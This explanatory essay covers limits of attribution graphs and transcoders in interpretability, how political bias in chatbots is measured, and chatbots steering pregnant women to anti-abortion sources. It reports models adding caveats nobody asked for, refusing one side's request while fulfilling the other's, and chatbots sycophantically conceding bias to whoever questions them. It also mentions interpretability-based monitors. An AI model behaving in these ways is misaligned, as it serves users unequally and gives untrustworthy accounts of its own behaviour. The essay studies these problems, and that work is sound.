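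A drawback is the number of feature pairs, which reaches 40,000 for a single head and two positions with 200 active features each. The features may also suit the task poorly, because most dictionaries are trained to reproduce activations or MLP outputs, not attention scores. Query-key transcoders are meant to learn features for the scores directly. The OpenMOSS team's replacement for attention layers is another attempt to include attention in the graph.

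### Features that are absent because something suppressed them

An attribution graph includes only active features. If one feature switches another off, the graph shows neither the inactive feature nor the suppression.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, it answers partly because features for familiar people suppress its "can't answer" features. A standard attribution graph for the answer "basketball" has no node for the suppressed features because they are inactive.

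For abortion, the omission of inactive features from the graph matters most when a model gives a direct answer. Suppose a hedging feature normally receives an input of +4, and a request for a one-word answer adds −5. The total is below the threshold, so the feature is inactive and the graph doesn't include it. A reader would see why the model answered "Legal" rather than "Illegal", but not why it answered directly instead of hedging.

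In principle, the program could trace the inputs of an inactive feature as it does for an active one. But a dictionary can have 30 million features, and nearly all of them are inactive for uninteresting reasons, so the researcher has to choose which ones to trace. A simple way is to trace a similar prompt that does produce a hedge, note which features are active there, and compute what suppressed them on the original prompt.

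### Readable graphs are a selected sample

With the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes by about a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Ameisen and colleagues say the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

A researcher can spend hours on an attribution graph and still not understand it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. A reader who has seen only the Dallas graph will therefore overestimate how often the method works.

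The success rate also makes selective reporting a risk. A researcher could word a question about abortion in several ways and publish only the clearest graph. If each wording had an independent one-in-four chance of giving a readable graph, trying eight would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one. The model may process the wording that gave the readable graph differently from the other seven. Researchers should report how many wordings they tried and whether the explanation from the readable graph predicts the model's answers to the rest.

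Even a readable graph with successful interventions can suggest an explanation that is too neat. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. If it were doubling the remaining digit, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Both results fit the broader claim that the last digit has its own path, but the second contradicts the explanation that Haiku doubles the remaining digit.

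### The right output by a different route

A transcoder can match an MLP layer's output without computing it in the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) calls a replacement mechanistically unfaithful if it gets its output by a different mechanism from the original. For example, different sorting algorithms turn the same list into the same sorted list.

Olah built a case in which the true mechanism is known. The original "model" takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

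yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Every output depends on only one input. A transcoder trained on random inputs found almost exactly this solution.

Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so often that it made up 5 percent of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature for p:

contribution to y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This feature detects the whole pattern and outputs the whole answer. The original model has nothing like it. The transcoder's training penalty on active features favours this memorised solution, which needs only one active feature for p instead of the three that the faithful solution needs.

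The error is invisible on p itself but appears as soon as the input changes slightly. In a simplified version with λ = 1 and b = 2, only the memorised feature is active near p:

| Input (first three numbers) | Original model | Memorised feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

Lowering the first input lowers all three outputs in the transcoder but only one in the model. A graph for p would falsely show each output depending on all three inputs, and it would have no error node to reveal the mistake.

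Common phrases about abortion could be examples of p, because slogans and standard formulas recur constantly in transcoders' training text. A transcoder might learn a single feature for such a phrase even if the model handles its words separately. The graph would then support the "stock phrase" hypothesis from the earlier protocol only because of how the transcoder was trained. But models do memorise some phrases, and a single feature for one of those is accurate. The graph looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the researcher has to change a word in the phrase and compare the original model's response with the one the transcoder predicts.

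Olah also tried a repair. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes for a small change in each input, and it differs sharply between the two rows of mechanisms above. Adding a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians,

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

removed the memorised feature, although some of the others remained slightly distorted. Computing the full penalty would be very expensive, but random test directions give a cheap estimate. In a real model, a perfect match may not even be desirable, because neurons that share several concepts would add irrelevant detail to the Jacobian. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and a toy model can't show how often this happens in a language model. It does show that a low reconstruction error is no guarantee of the right mechanism.

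### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders can be less faithful to the model's mechanism than per-layer ones, because an early feature can write directly to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML in 2026, argues that these transcoders can represent a multi-step computation as a single step.

A longer post with the same title gives the details of a two-layer model that the researchers built by hand. It receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

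e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, both pairs differ. The first layer gives e = 1, g = 1 and f = h = 0. The second layer gives i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one pair differed, i would be 1 − 1 = 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced every output perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table and never activated a feature in the second. Four of the eight each responded to one of the input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at the same time.

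Removing e from the residual stream before the second layer reads it shows the difference:

| | Original model | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Source of i | e and g | a lookup feature that reads a, b, c and d |
| i with nothing removed | 1 | 1 |
| i with e removed | 0 | 1 |

According to the transcoder's graph, e has no effect on the answer. In the model, the answer depends on it.

The training objective encourages this because an extra decoder vector adds much less to the sparsity penalty than an extra feature does. If a feature with one decoder vector of length 1 gets a second one of the same length, the joint length used in the penalty rises from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. Activating a separate feature in the later layer would bring the total to 2. With ten layers, the total is about 3.2 for a single feature and 10 for separate features, and the tanh in the penalty makes the shortcut's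 penalty smaller still.

There is some evidence of the same tendency in real models. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top logit in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it built up steadily. I'd expect some of this even from a perfectly faithful cross-layer transcoder, because it is designed to replace a chain of repeated features with the earliest one. The researchers call the evidence indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

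They also compared the two kinds of transcoder on the text of the MIT software licence, which Gemma has memorised. The per-layer transcoder contained abstract features that could steer the model and that the cross-layer one lacked. One reader replied that the cross-layer transcoder might just have missed a feature in this case. Another argued that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The response to this was that two ways of multiplying can agree on every input and still be different algorithms. I think that response is right for someone who wants to know how a model reached a stance, because the two circuits in the table above agree on every normal input but disagree once a step is removed.

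An attribution graph about abortion could omit the step a researcher hopes to find. The model might recognise abortion, classify it as a contested topic, and then choose a cautious opening. A cross-layer transcoder could merge these steps into one feature that activates on "abortion" and promotes "complex", and a reader would wrongly conclude that the word alone triggers the hedge. Cross-layer transcoders don't always hide intermediate steps, since the Dallas graph was built with one and still shows the Texas step. But a step's absence from the graph is only weak evidence that the model skipped it, and researchers won't run an intervention on a step they don't see there.

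The obvious fix is to penalise the decoder vectors for each layer separately. Someone who tried this on Qwen3 models reported that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. For now, the practical approach is to trace the same prompt with both kinds of transcoder, which is already possible for Gemma 2, and investigate any step that appears in only one of the resulting graphs.

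### A test on a known mechanism

One useful check on circuit tracing is to apply it to a mechanism in a real language model that researchers have already worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 small on the year-span task, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had also studied. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the war's start and promote years after it, whatever the start year.

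Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which reached a token accuracy of 59 percent. They built a graph for the 1711 prompt, picked the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely years, and measured what these features do for about 100 other start years.

Goodfire used the graph to find relevant features. One in layer 8 was most active just before later dates in texts full of years, including a date in Roman numerals. Another responded to the largest number in a series, including series of prices and percentages. Goodfire also found features for odd and even numbers, which it hadn't expected.

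But several features depend less on the start year than the known neurons do. The layer 8 feature promotes years above 12, and especially above 60, almost regardless of when the war began. It would promote 1762 as the end of a war that started in 1790. Another feature responds only to start years from 6 to 14 and promotes end years from about 10 to 30. So the graph recovered parts that work for 1711 but did not recover the general rule. Goodfire suggests many similar features may cover other ranges, and measuring each feature in isolation may hide what they do together.

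A graph of one question about abortion could be just as narrow. A feature that promotes "Legal" in that graph might do the same for theft, or for the question "Should abortion be banned?" It would then be promoting the word whatever the question, rather than representing a position on abortion. Goodfire's second step is an easy way to check, because it measures the effects of one graph's features on many related prompts.

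One might instead try to read general circuits from the fixed weights between features, without choosing a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of these weights are misleading. All features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. They therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of how much the features are active together:

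adjusted weight from s to t = weight · average(a_s · a_t) / average(a_t)

This made the connections of a feature for naming games much easier to interpret, but it works badly for suppression. If s always switches t off, the product a_s · a_t is always zero and the connection disappears. This is a serious gap on a question where one consideration may suppress another.

### Other dictionaries give other features

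The features also depend on chance, because training starts from random numbers and a different start leads to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting numbers. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. They didn't test transcoders, but transcoders learn their features in much the same way.

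Two different dictionaries can both describe a model correctly. One might have a single feature for abortion law, and another might have separate features for court rulings and state bans. Olah distinguishes unfaithfulness from this kind of problem, in which a dictionary describes the true mechanism but in a way that makes it harder to understand. A claim about an individual feature, such as "the bodily autonomy feature raised the verdict by 2 points", may be true of one dictionary and have no counterpart in another. A claim such as "suppressing what represents bodily autonomy lowers the verdict" can be tested in both, and researchers should prefer claims that can still hold when the dictionary changes.

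### From circuits to descriptions in words

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to fully explain how models compute. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to break networks into interpretable parts and describe how they interact, but a complete account proved difficult. It now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

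Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with a flaw in attribution graphs. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text catches less. Claude and other systems have also misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and a method that takes hours per prompt is poorly suited to that work. Tools that translate a model's activations into text have improved faster. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

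Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector h, from a single layer and token, and writes a short text about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to recover the vector.

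Training rewards the pair for making the recovered vector close to h. This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first train both networks on summaries of passages, then penalise the verbaliser when its text departs too far from ordinary language. The trained systems recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

The text descriptions can point researchers to causes they hadn't thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. An attribution graph of one Russian word probably wouldn't have led them there as quickly.

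Researchers can also edit these descriptions to steer the model. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would have ended in "rabbit", they changed the description to mention a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time.

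A description summarizes what a vector seems to contain at one point in the model, but unlike a graph, it doesn't show which words put that content there or how much the content raised the logit of "Legal". For example, the description at the end of an abortion prompt might mention a controversial topic, a wish for balance and a woman's right to choose. All, some or none of these might have affected the answer.

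Descriptions also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these errors usually fit the theme of the text. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. A stance is also a detail, so a description could correctly report that the model is representing the abortion debate but name the wrong side. The researchers look for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more likely to be true, and check important ones by other means, including attribution graphs.

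Anthropic is also developing a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. The version Anthropic described in October 2026 was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It could suggest that a "contested topic" step exists even where a cross-layer transcoder had skipped it.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata says the outlook for understanding mechanisms may be far better than he had feared. If he is right about neurons, several of these problems would be less serious, since a graph of neurons has no transcoder that could memorise phrases or skip layers. The problems of frozen attention, suppressed units and the selection of readable prompts would remain. Mowshowitz considers the work an important advance but doesn't think it shows that interpretability is about to be solved. Olah, who wrote the clearest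 warning about unfaithful transcoders, still thinks better training could fix the problem.

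## Can a graph show that an answer is biased?

Even a perfectly accurate attribution graph describes only one answer to one prompt, but bias usually means a difference between answers. A model that writes a forceful case for legal abortion on request isn't biased if it writes an equally forceful case for a ban when asked. Researchers therefore look for bias by comparing the answers a model gives to matched requests. A graph may then help explain any difference they find.

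### Comparing answers to opposing requests

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published assessments of its models' political bias using a method called Paired Prompts, which gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens healthcare. Another model grades the answers on whether they are equally detailed and engaged, whether they add opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

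In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all scored 99 percent, according to *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (Financial Express, 2026).

A model with a high score may still be biased. Anthropic asked three outside organisations to assess Claude. One of them, the Foundation for American Innovation, found that Sonnet 4.5, the model that had scored 94 percent, was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions. The other two found that Claude rarely refused but sometimes added unrequested caveats, such as an opposing viewpoint in an email written to support a cause.

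Scores also depend on which model does the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes grading 250 prompts again with GPT-5 instead of Claude, and the results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. On abortion, such an answer might summarize both sides instead of making the argument the user wanted.

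### Differences in tone, and training against them

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* looks for subtler differences, which it calls covert political bias. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request. When asked for the same critique of Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered to criticise specific doctrines or movements instead. Someone who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

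The study's benchmark has 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asks the model to argue for and against each. A judge model then gives two scores:

- **Sentiment consistency** compares the rhetoric of the two answers. The judge works from a list of 38 techniques in seven categories, including selective use of facts, loaded framing and double standards of evidence. One technique is "nut-picking", which means presenting a group's most extreme members as typical.
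- **Helpfulness consistency** grades each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and averages the grades.

A model does well on sentiment but badly on helpfulness if it answers everything with the same cautious hedge, and does the reverse if it adopts whatever slant the user invites.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, an open Alibaba model, to do well on both. For about 500 prompts, the training judge compared the model's answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and placed it on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). The reward was

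reward = (closeness to the midpoint, 3) × (helpfulness)

Multiplying the two prevents the model from earning a high reward for a balanced but empty answer. On about 500 other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness. The results below are in percent and include a separate test of even-handedness on Anthropic's public set of paired requests.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
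|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 |

The training worked well by these measures. Whether a model looks biased depends heavily on the test, though. In the table, GPT-5.5 scored 90 percent on even-handedness but only 38 percent on sentiment consistency. It evidently helps both sides about equally often but writes about them quite differently.

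Helpfulness consistency averages the grades for both sides, so it can hide a difference between them. Suppose the three grades count as 0, 50 and 100 percent. A model that is always fully helpful to the left and only partially helpful to the right would score 75 percent. So would a model that gives both sides fully helpful answers half the time and partially helpful answers the other half. A researcher looking for bias on abortion should therefore report the score for each side.

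What counts as "balanced" depends on the examples and the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the left- and right-leaning examples and scored the training answers, while GPT-5.5 scored the final results. If Gemini's examples lean to one side overall, the midpoint between them does too. The topics are also mostly American or Western, and every test was a single exchange.

A simpler remedy, giving Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, was less successful. Sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness consistency fell at about the same rate.

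### Graphs of mirrored requests

Output tests can show that a model treats two sides differently, but the difference could have several causes. The model might have learned more arguments for one side, be more prone to add caveats to the other, or associate one side with harm. Building a graph for each request in the pair could help a researcher tell these causes apart.

Take the unrequested caveat in a supportive email. One user asks for an email in favour of legal abortion and another asks for one in favour of a ban. At the end of the argument, the model can either write "However" or sign off with "Sincerely". The researcher traces the gap between those two logits in both emails and then ablates groups of features. These numbers are invented:

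| Ablated features | Gap, email for legal abortion | Gap, email for a ban | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3.0 | +1.0 | 4.0 |
| "add a caveat" | −3.2 | −2.8 | 0.4 |
| party politics | −2.9 | +0.8 | 3.7 |
| 20 random sets, range | | | 3.6 to 4.3 |

Without any intervention, the model is about 20 times less likely to write "However" than "Sincerely" in the email for legal abortion, and 2.7 times more likely to do so in the email for a ban. Ablating the caveat features removes nearly all of this difference, while ablating the party-politics features changes it no more than ablating a random set might. The caveat habit therefore explains the difference much better than a party preference does.

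The researcher would still have to find out why the caveat features are more active in one email than in the other. A caveat may be justified if the email for a ban contains a false medical claim, but if the two emails are equally accurate, the difference looks more like bias.

The same approach could show what consistency training changes. The study measured only outputs, so it is unclear whether the training weakened whatever produced the uneven answers or taught the model to compensate for it. Transcoders already exist for Qwen3-14B, so comparing the model before and after training is feasible, although transcoders trained on the original model may fit the retrained copy less well.

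### What active features do not establish

Features related to religion may well be active when a model answers a question about abortion, because religious arguments are a familiar part of the debate. Their activity doesn't show that the answer is based on religion. The features might be responding to the subject, or they might make the model's answer less likely. Suppose the logit of "Legal" exceeds that of "Illegal" by 2, and ablating the religious features raises the gap to 3. The features were then reducing the gap, and the model answered "Legal" in spite of them.

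A researcher who claims that an answer is religious would need to show that ablating these features shifts the model's output away from that answer more than ablating random features does. The effect should also appear when the question is reversed, for example from "Should abortion be legal?" to "Should abortion be banned?", so that the same stance requires the opposite word.

Counting features can also mislead, because some features contribute more to the answer than others. If a graph contains twelve features labelled with law that each add 0.1 to the gap, and two labelled with morality that each add 0.9, the legal features contribute 1.2 in total and the moral ones 1.8. A reader who relied on the counts might wrongly conclude that the model ignores ethics. The count would also change with a different dictionary. Counting clusters of units with similar descriptions has the same weakness,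 because the number depends on where the cluster boundaries fall.

The wording of the question may also favour one kind of feature. "Should abortion be legal?" contains the word "legal", so the researcher should build a second graph for "Is abortion morally acceptable?" and ablate the moral features in both. If neither answer changes, but the same ablation changes answers to other moral questions, the model's answers on abortion may really not depend on moral considerations. Even then, a feature for the right to bodily autonomy could be classed as moral or legal, so the result would depend partly on who sorted the features.

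An edge from a partisan feature to the output represents an effect, but it doesn't by itself show that the answer is biased. A feature for Democratic policy might raise "Legal" and "Illegal" equally, or the model might be using it to report what Democrats believe. When a user asks for an argument, such an edge may also be part of how the model properly fulfills the request. Suppose a feature for Democratic positions adds 1.5 to the logit of a key word in the argument for legality, and a feature for Republican positions adds 1.5 to the logit of a key word in the argument for a ban. Each graph looks partisan by itself, even though the model treats the two requests alike.

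To show partisanship, the researcher would compare both graphs and ablate each party's features in turn. If the question asks for the model's own view, testing other issues would also help. If ablating the Democratic features moved the answers on abortion, taxes and guns away from that party's positions, while ablating the Republican features did little, the researcher could reasonably conclude that the answers depend on a party leaning. The steering experiments described earlier don't establish this, because a partisan direction can change an answer without having shaped the original one.

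### How a biased source can reach an unbiased model

In July 2026, the news site openDemocracy published an investigation called "AI agents are nudging pregnant women to anti-abortion sources". According to the site's newsletter introducing it, *AI, Abortions and India’s Cockroach Party* (2026), Carlotta Dutto and other journalists created three fictional women with unexpected pregnancies and asked four chatbots for advice.

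la diaria's *Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación*, a Spanish version of the report, gives the details. The journalists put 270 questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.8, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.3 in English, German and Italian. All four chatbots gave information from or links to ProFemina, a counselling service that opposes abortion and is affiliated with the American group Heartbeat International. They often mixed material from health services and campaign groups without saying which was which.

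*Gut gemeint, schlecht informiert* (Chernobylskaya, 2026) describes what appears to be the same test, with 36 conversations between February and April 2026. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch also published results. It found that at least a quarter of queries produced a link to an anti-abortion website, and that ProFemina appeared in about 17 percent of responses (quoted in Moore, 2026, *Irish MEPs write to Health Minister*). Questions about other women's experiences produced the most problematic answers.

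Part of the explanation may lie outside the models. *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia* (2026), an issue of the abortion-rights newsletter Abortion, Every Day, quotes openDemocracy as saying that medical institutions have fewer resources and incentives to make their pages easy for algorithms to find, while anti-abortion groups have spent years filling the internet with "well-tagged content". The newsletter adds that Campaign for Accountability (2025), which tested five AI answer engines, found much the same.

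When a chatbot searches the web, a search engine selects pages, and software adds text from them to the prompt before the model writes its answer. In a graph of that answer, the retrieved words are ordinary input tokens, so the graph could show that the name "ProFemina" on a page contributed to the same name in the reply. If it showed no contribution from the page, the model might have recalled the name from its training. But the graph can't show why the search engine returned that page, because the search happened before the computation that the graph describes. If the model wrote the search query, a separate graph could help explain the query, but not how the search engine ranked the results.

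In an invented example, 100 people ask a model about abortion. The search returns a campaign group's page for 60 of them and a health service's page for 20. When the model receives either page, it cites it half the time, so it cites the campaign group 30 times and the health service 10 times. Users see three times as many references to the campaign group, even though the model treats the two sources identically and every graph could be accurate.

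Researchers can separate the model's influence from the search engine's by choosing the pages themselves. They could give the model similar pages from an anti-abortion group and an abortion-rights group, then compare how often it cites each page and how often it identifies each group's position.

Graphs would be useful here because the chatbots often seemed able to recognise ProFemina's position but didn't mention it. Gemini linked to ProFemina five times for one of the fictional women, and later in the same conversation warned that such sites tend to belong to opponents of abortion. In an open model, a researcher could check whether features for advocacy are active when the model reads the page, and whether strengthening them makes the model add a warning.

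A chatbot's explanation of its own answer is much weaker evidence, because a model that tends to agree with its critics may agree that it is biased in either direction. When a journalist questioned ChatGPT about ProFemina, it agreed that it should have explained that the site wasn't a neutral medical source. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, had already obtained a concession about the opposite bias, when ChatGPT promised to stop calling the abortion provider Planned Parenthood "unbiased".

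### Whether balance is the right standard

In October 2026, 68 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission whether chatbots that direct pregnant women to anti-abortion websites could pose a "systemic risk" under EU law. InfoVaticana's *68 eurodiputados cuestionan que los chatbots remitan a webs provida* (2026), an article in a Catholic outlet, reports both sides of the dispute. AlgorithmWatch argues that the chatbots make it harder to tell official health information from anti-abortion advocacy. ADF International, a legal organisation that opposes abortion, calls the initiative censorship and says answers shouldn't show only material in favour of abortion. Heartbeat International says critics want to hide pregnancy centres from women.

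Opponents of abortion also complain about which sources chatbots use. Students for Life (2026) objects that ChatGPT tells users how to get an abortion even in states where it is illegal. Women on Web's *Artificial intelligence pathways to abortion care* reports that clicks from ChatGPT to the organisation's main website, where people can request abortion pills, rose from 431 in 2024 to 8,623 in 2025.

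InfoVaticana also describes a test by The Epoch Times, in which ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini all offered continuing the pregnancy, adoption and abortion as options for an unwanted pregnancy. This is consistent with the openDemocracy investigation, in which Chernobylskaya also found that the first answers were mostly accurate and usually set out the main options. A test that stops after the opening question would miss problems that arise when a user asks about other women's experiences.

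Treating both sides alike is a sensible standard when a user asks for arguments about whether abortion should be legal, but it is less useful for practical facts. In Germany, a woman who wants an abortion generally needs a counselling certificate, which Caritas, a Catholic welfare organisation, hasn't issued since 2002. In 11 of 12 German conversations, the chatbots listed Caritas alongside centres that do issue it. Including Caritas may look balanced, but leaving out that it doesn't issue the certificate could delay a woman who has little time.

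Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says political answers should be comprehensive, accurate and balanced. These aims can conflict, so it helps to score them separately. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which 90 percent of election answers from four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, but this combined figure doesn't show how many were biased. A 15-country study by the Media and Journalism Research Center instead treats neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone as separate dimensions.

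A graph can't show which standard to apply. If it showed that features for advocacy made a model less likely to recommend a pregnancy centre, ADF International could cite it as evidence of censorship, and AlgorithmWatch could cite it as evidence of proper caution.

People who agree that a model should be balanced may still disagree about where the middle is. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* suggests that tests like Anthropic's are a response to the Trump administration's demand that chatbots not be "woke". The consistency-training researchers acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position, and suggest that developers could aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly instead. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of American adults wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, so a model trained to stand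 halfway between the two sides wouldn't represent the majority.
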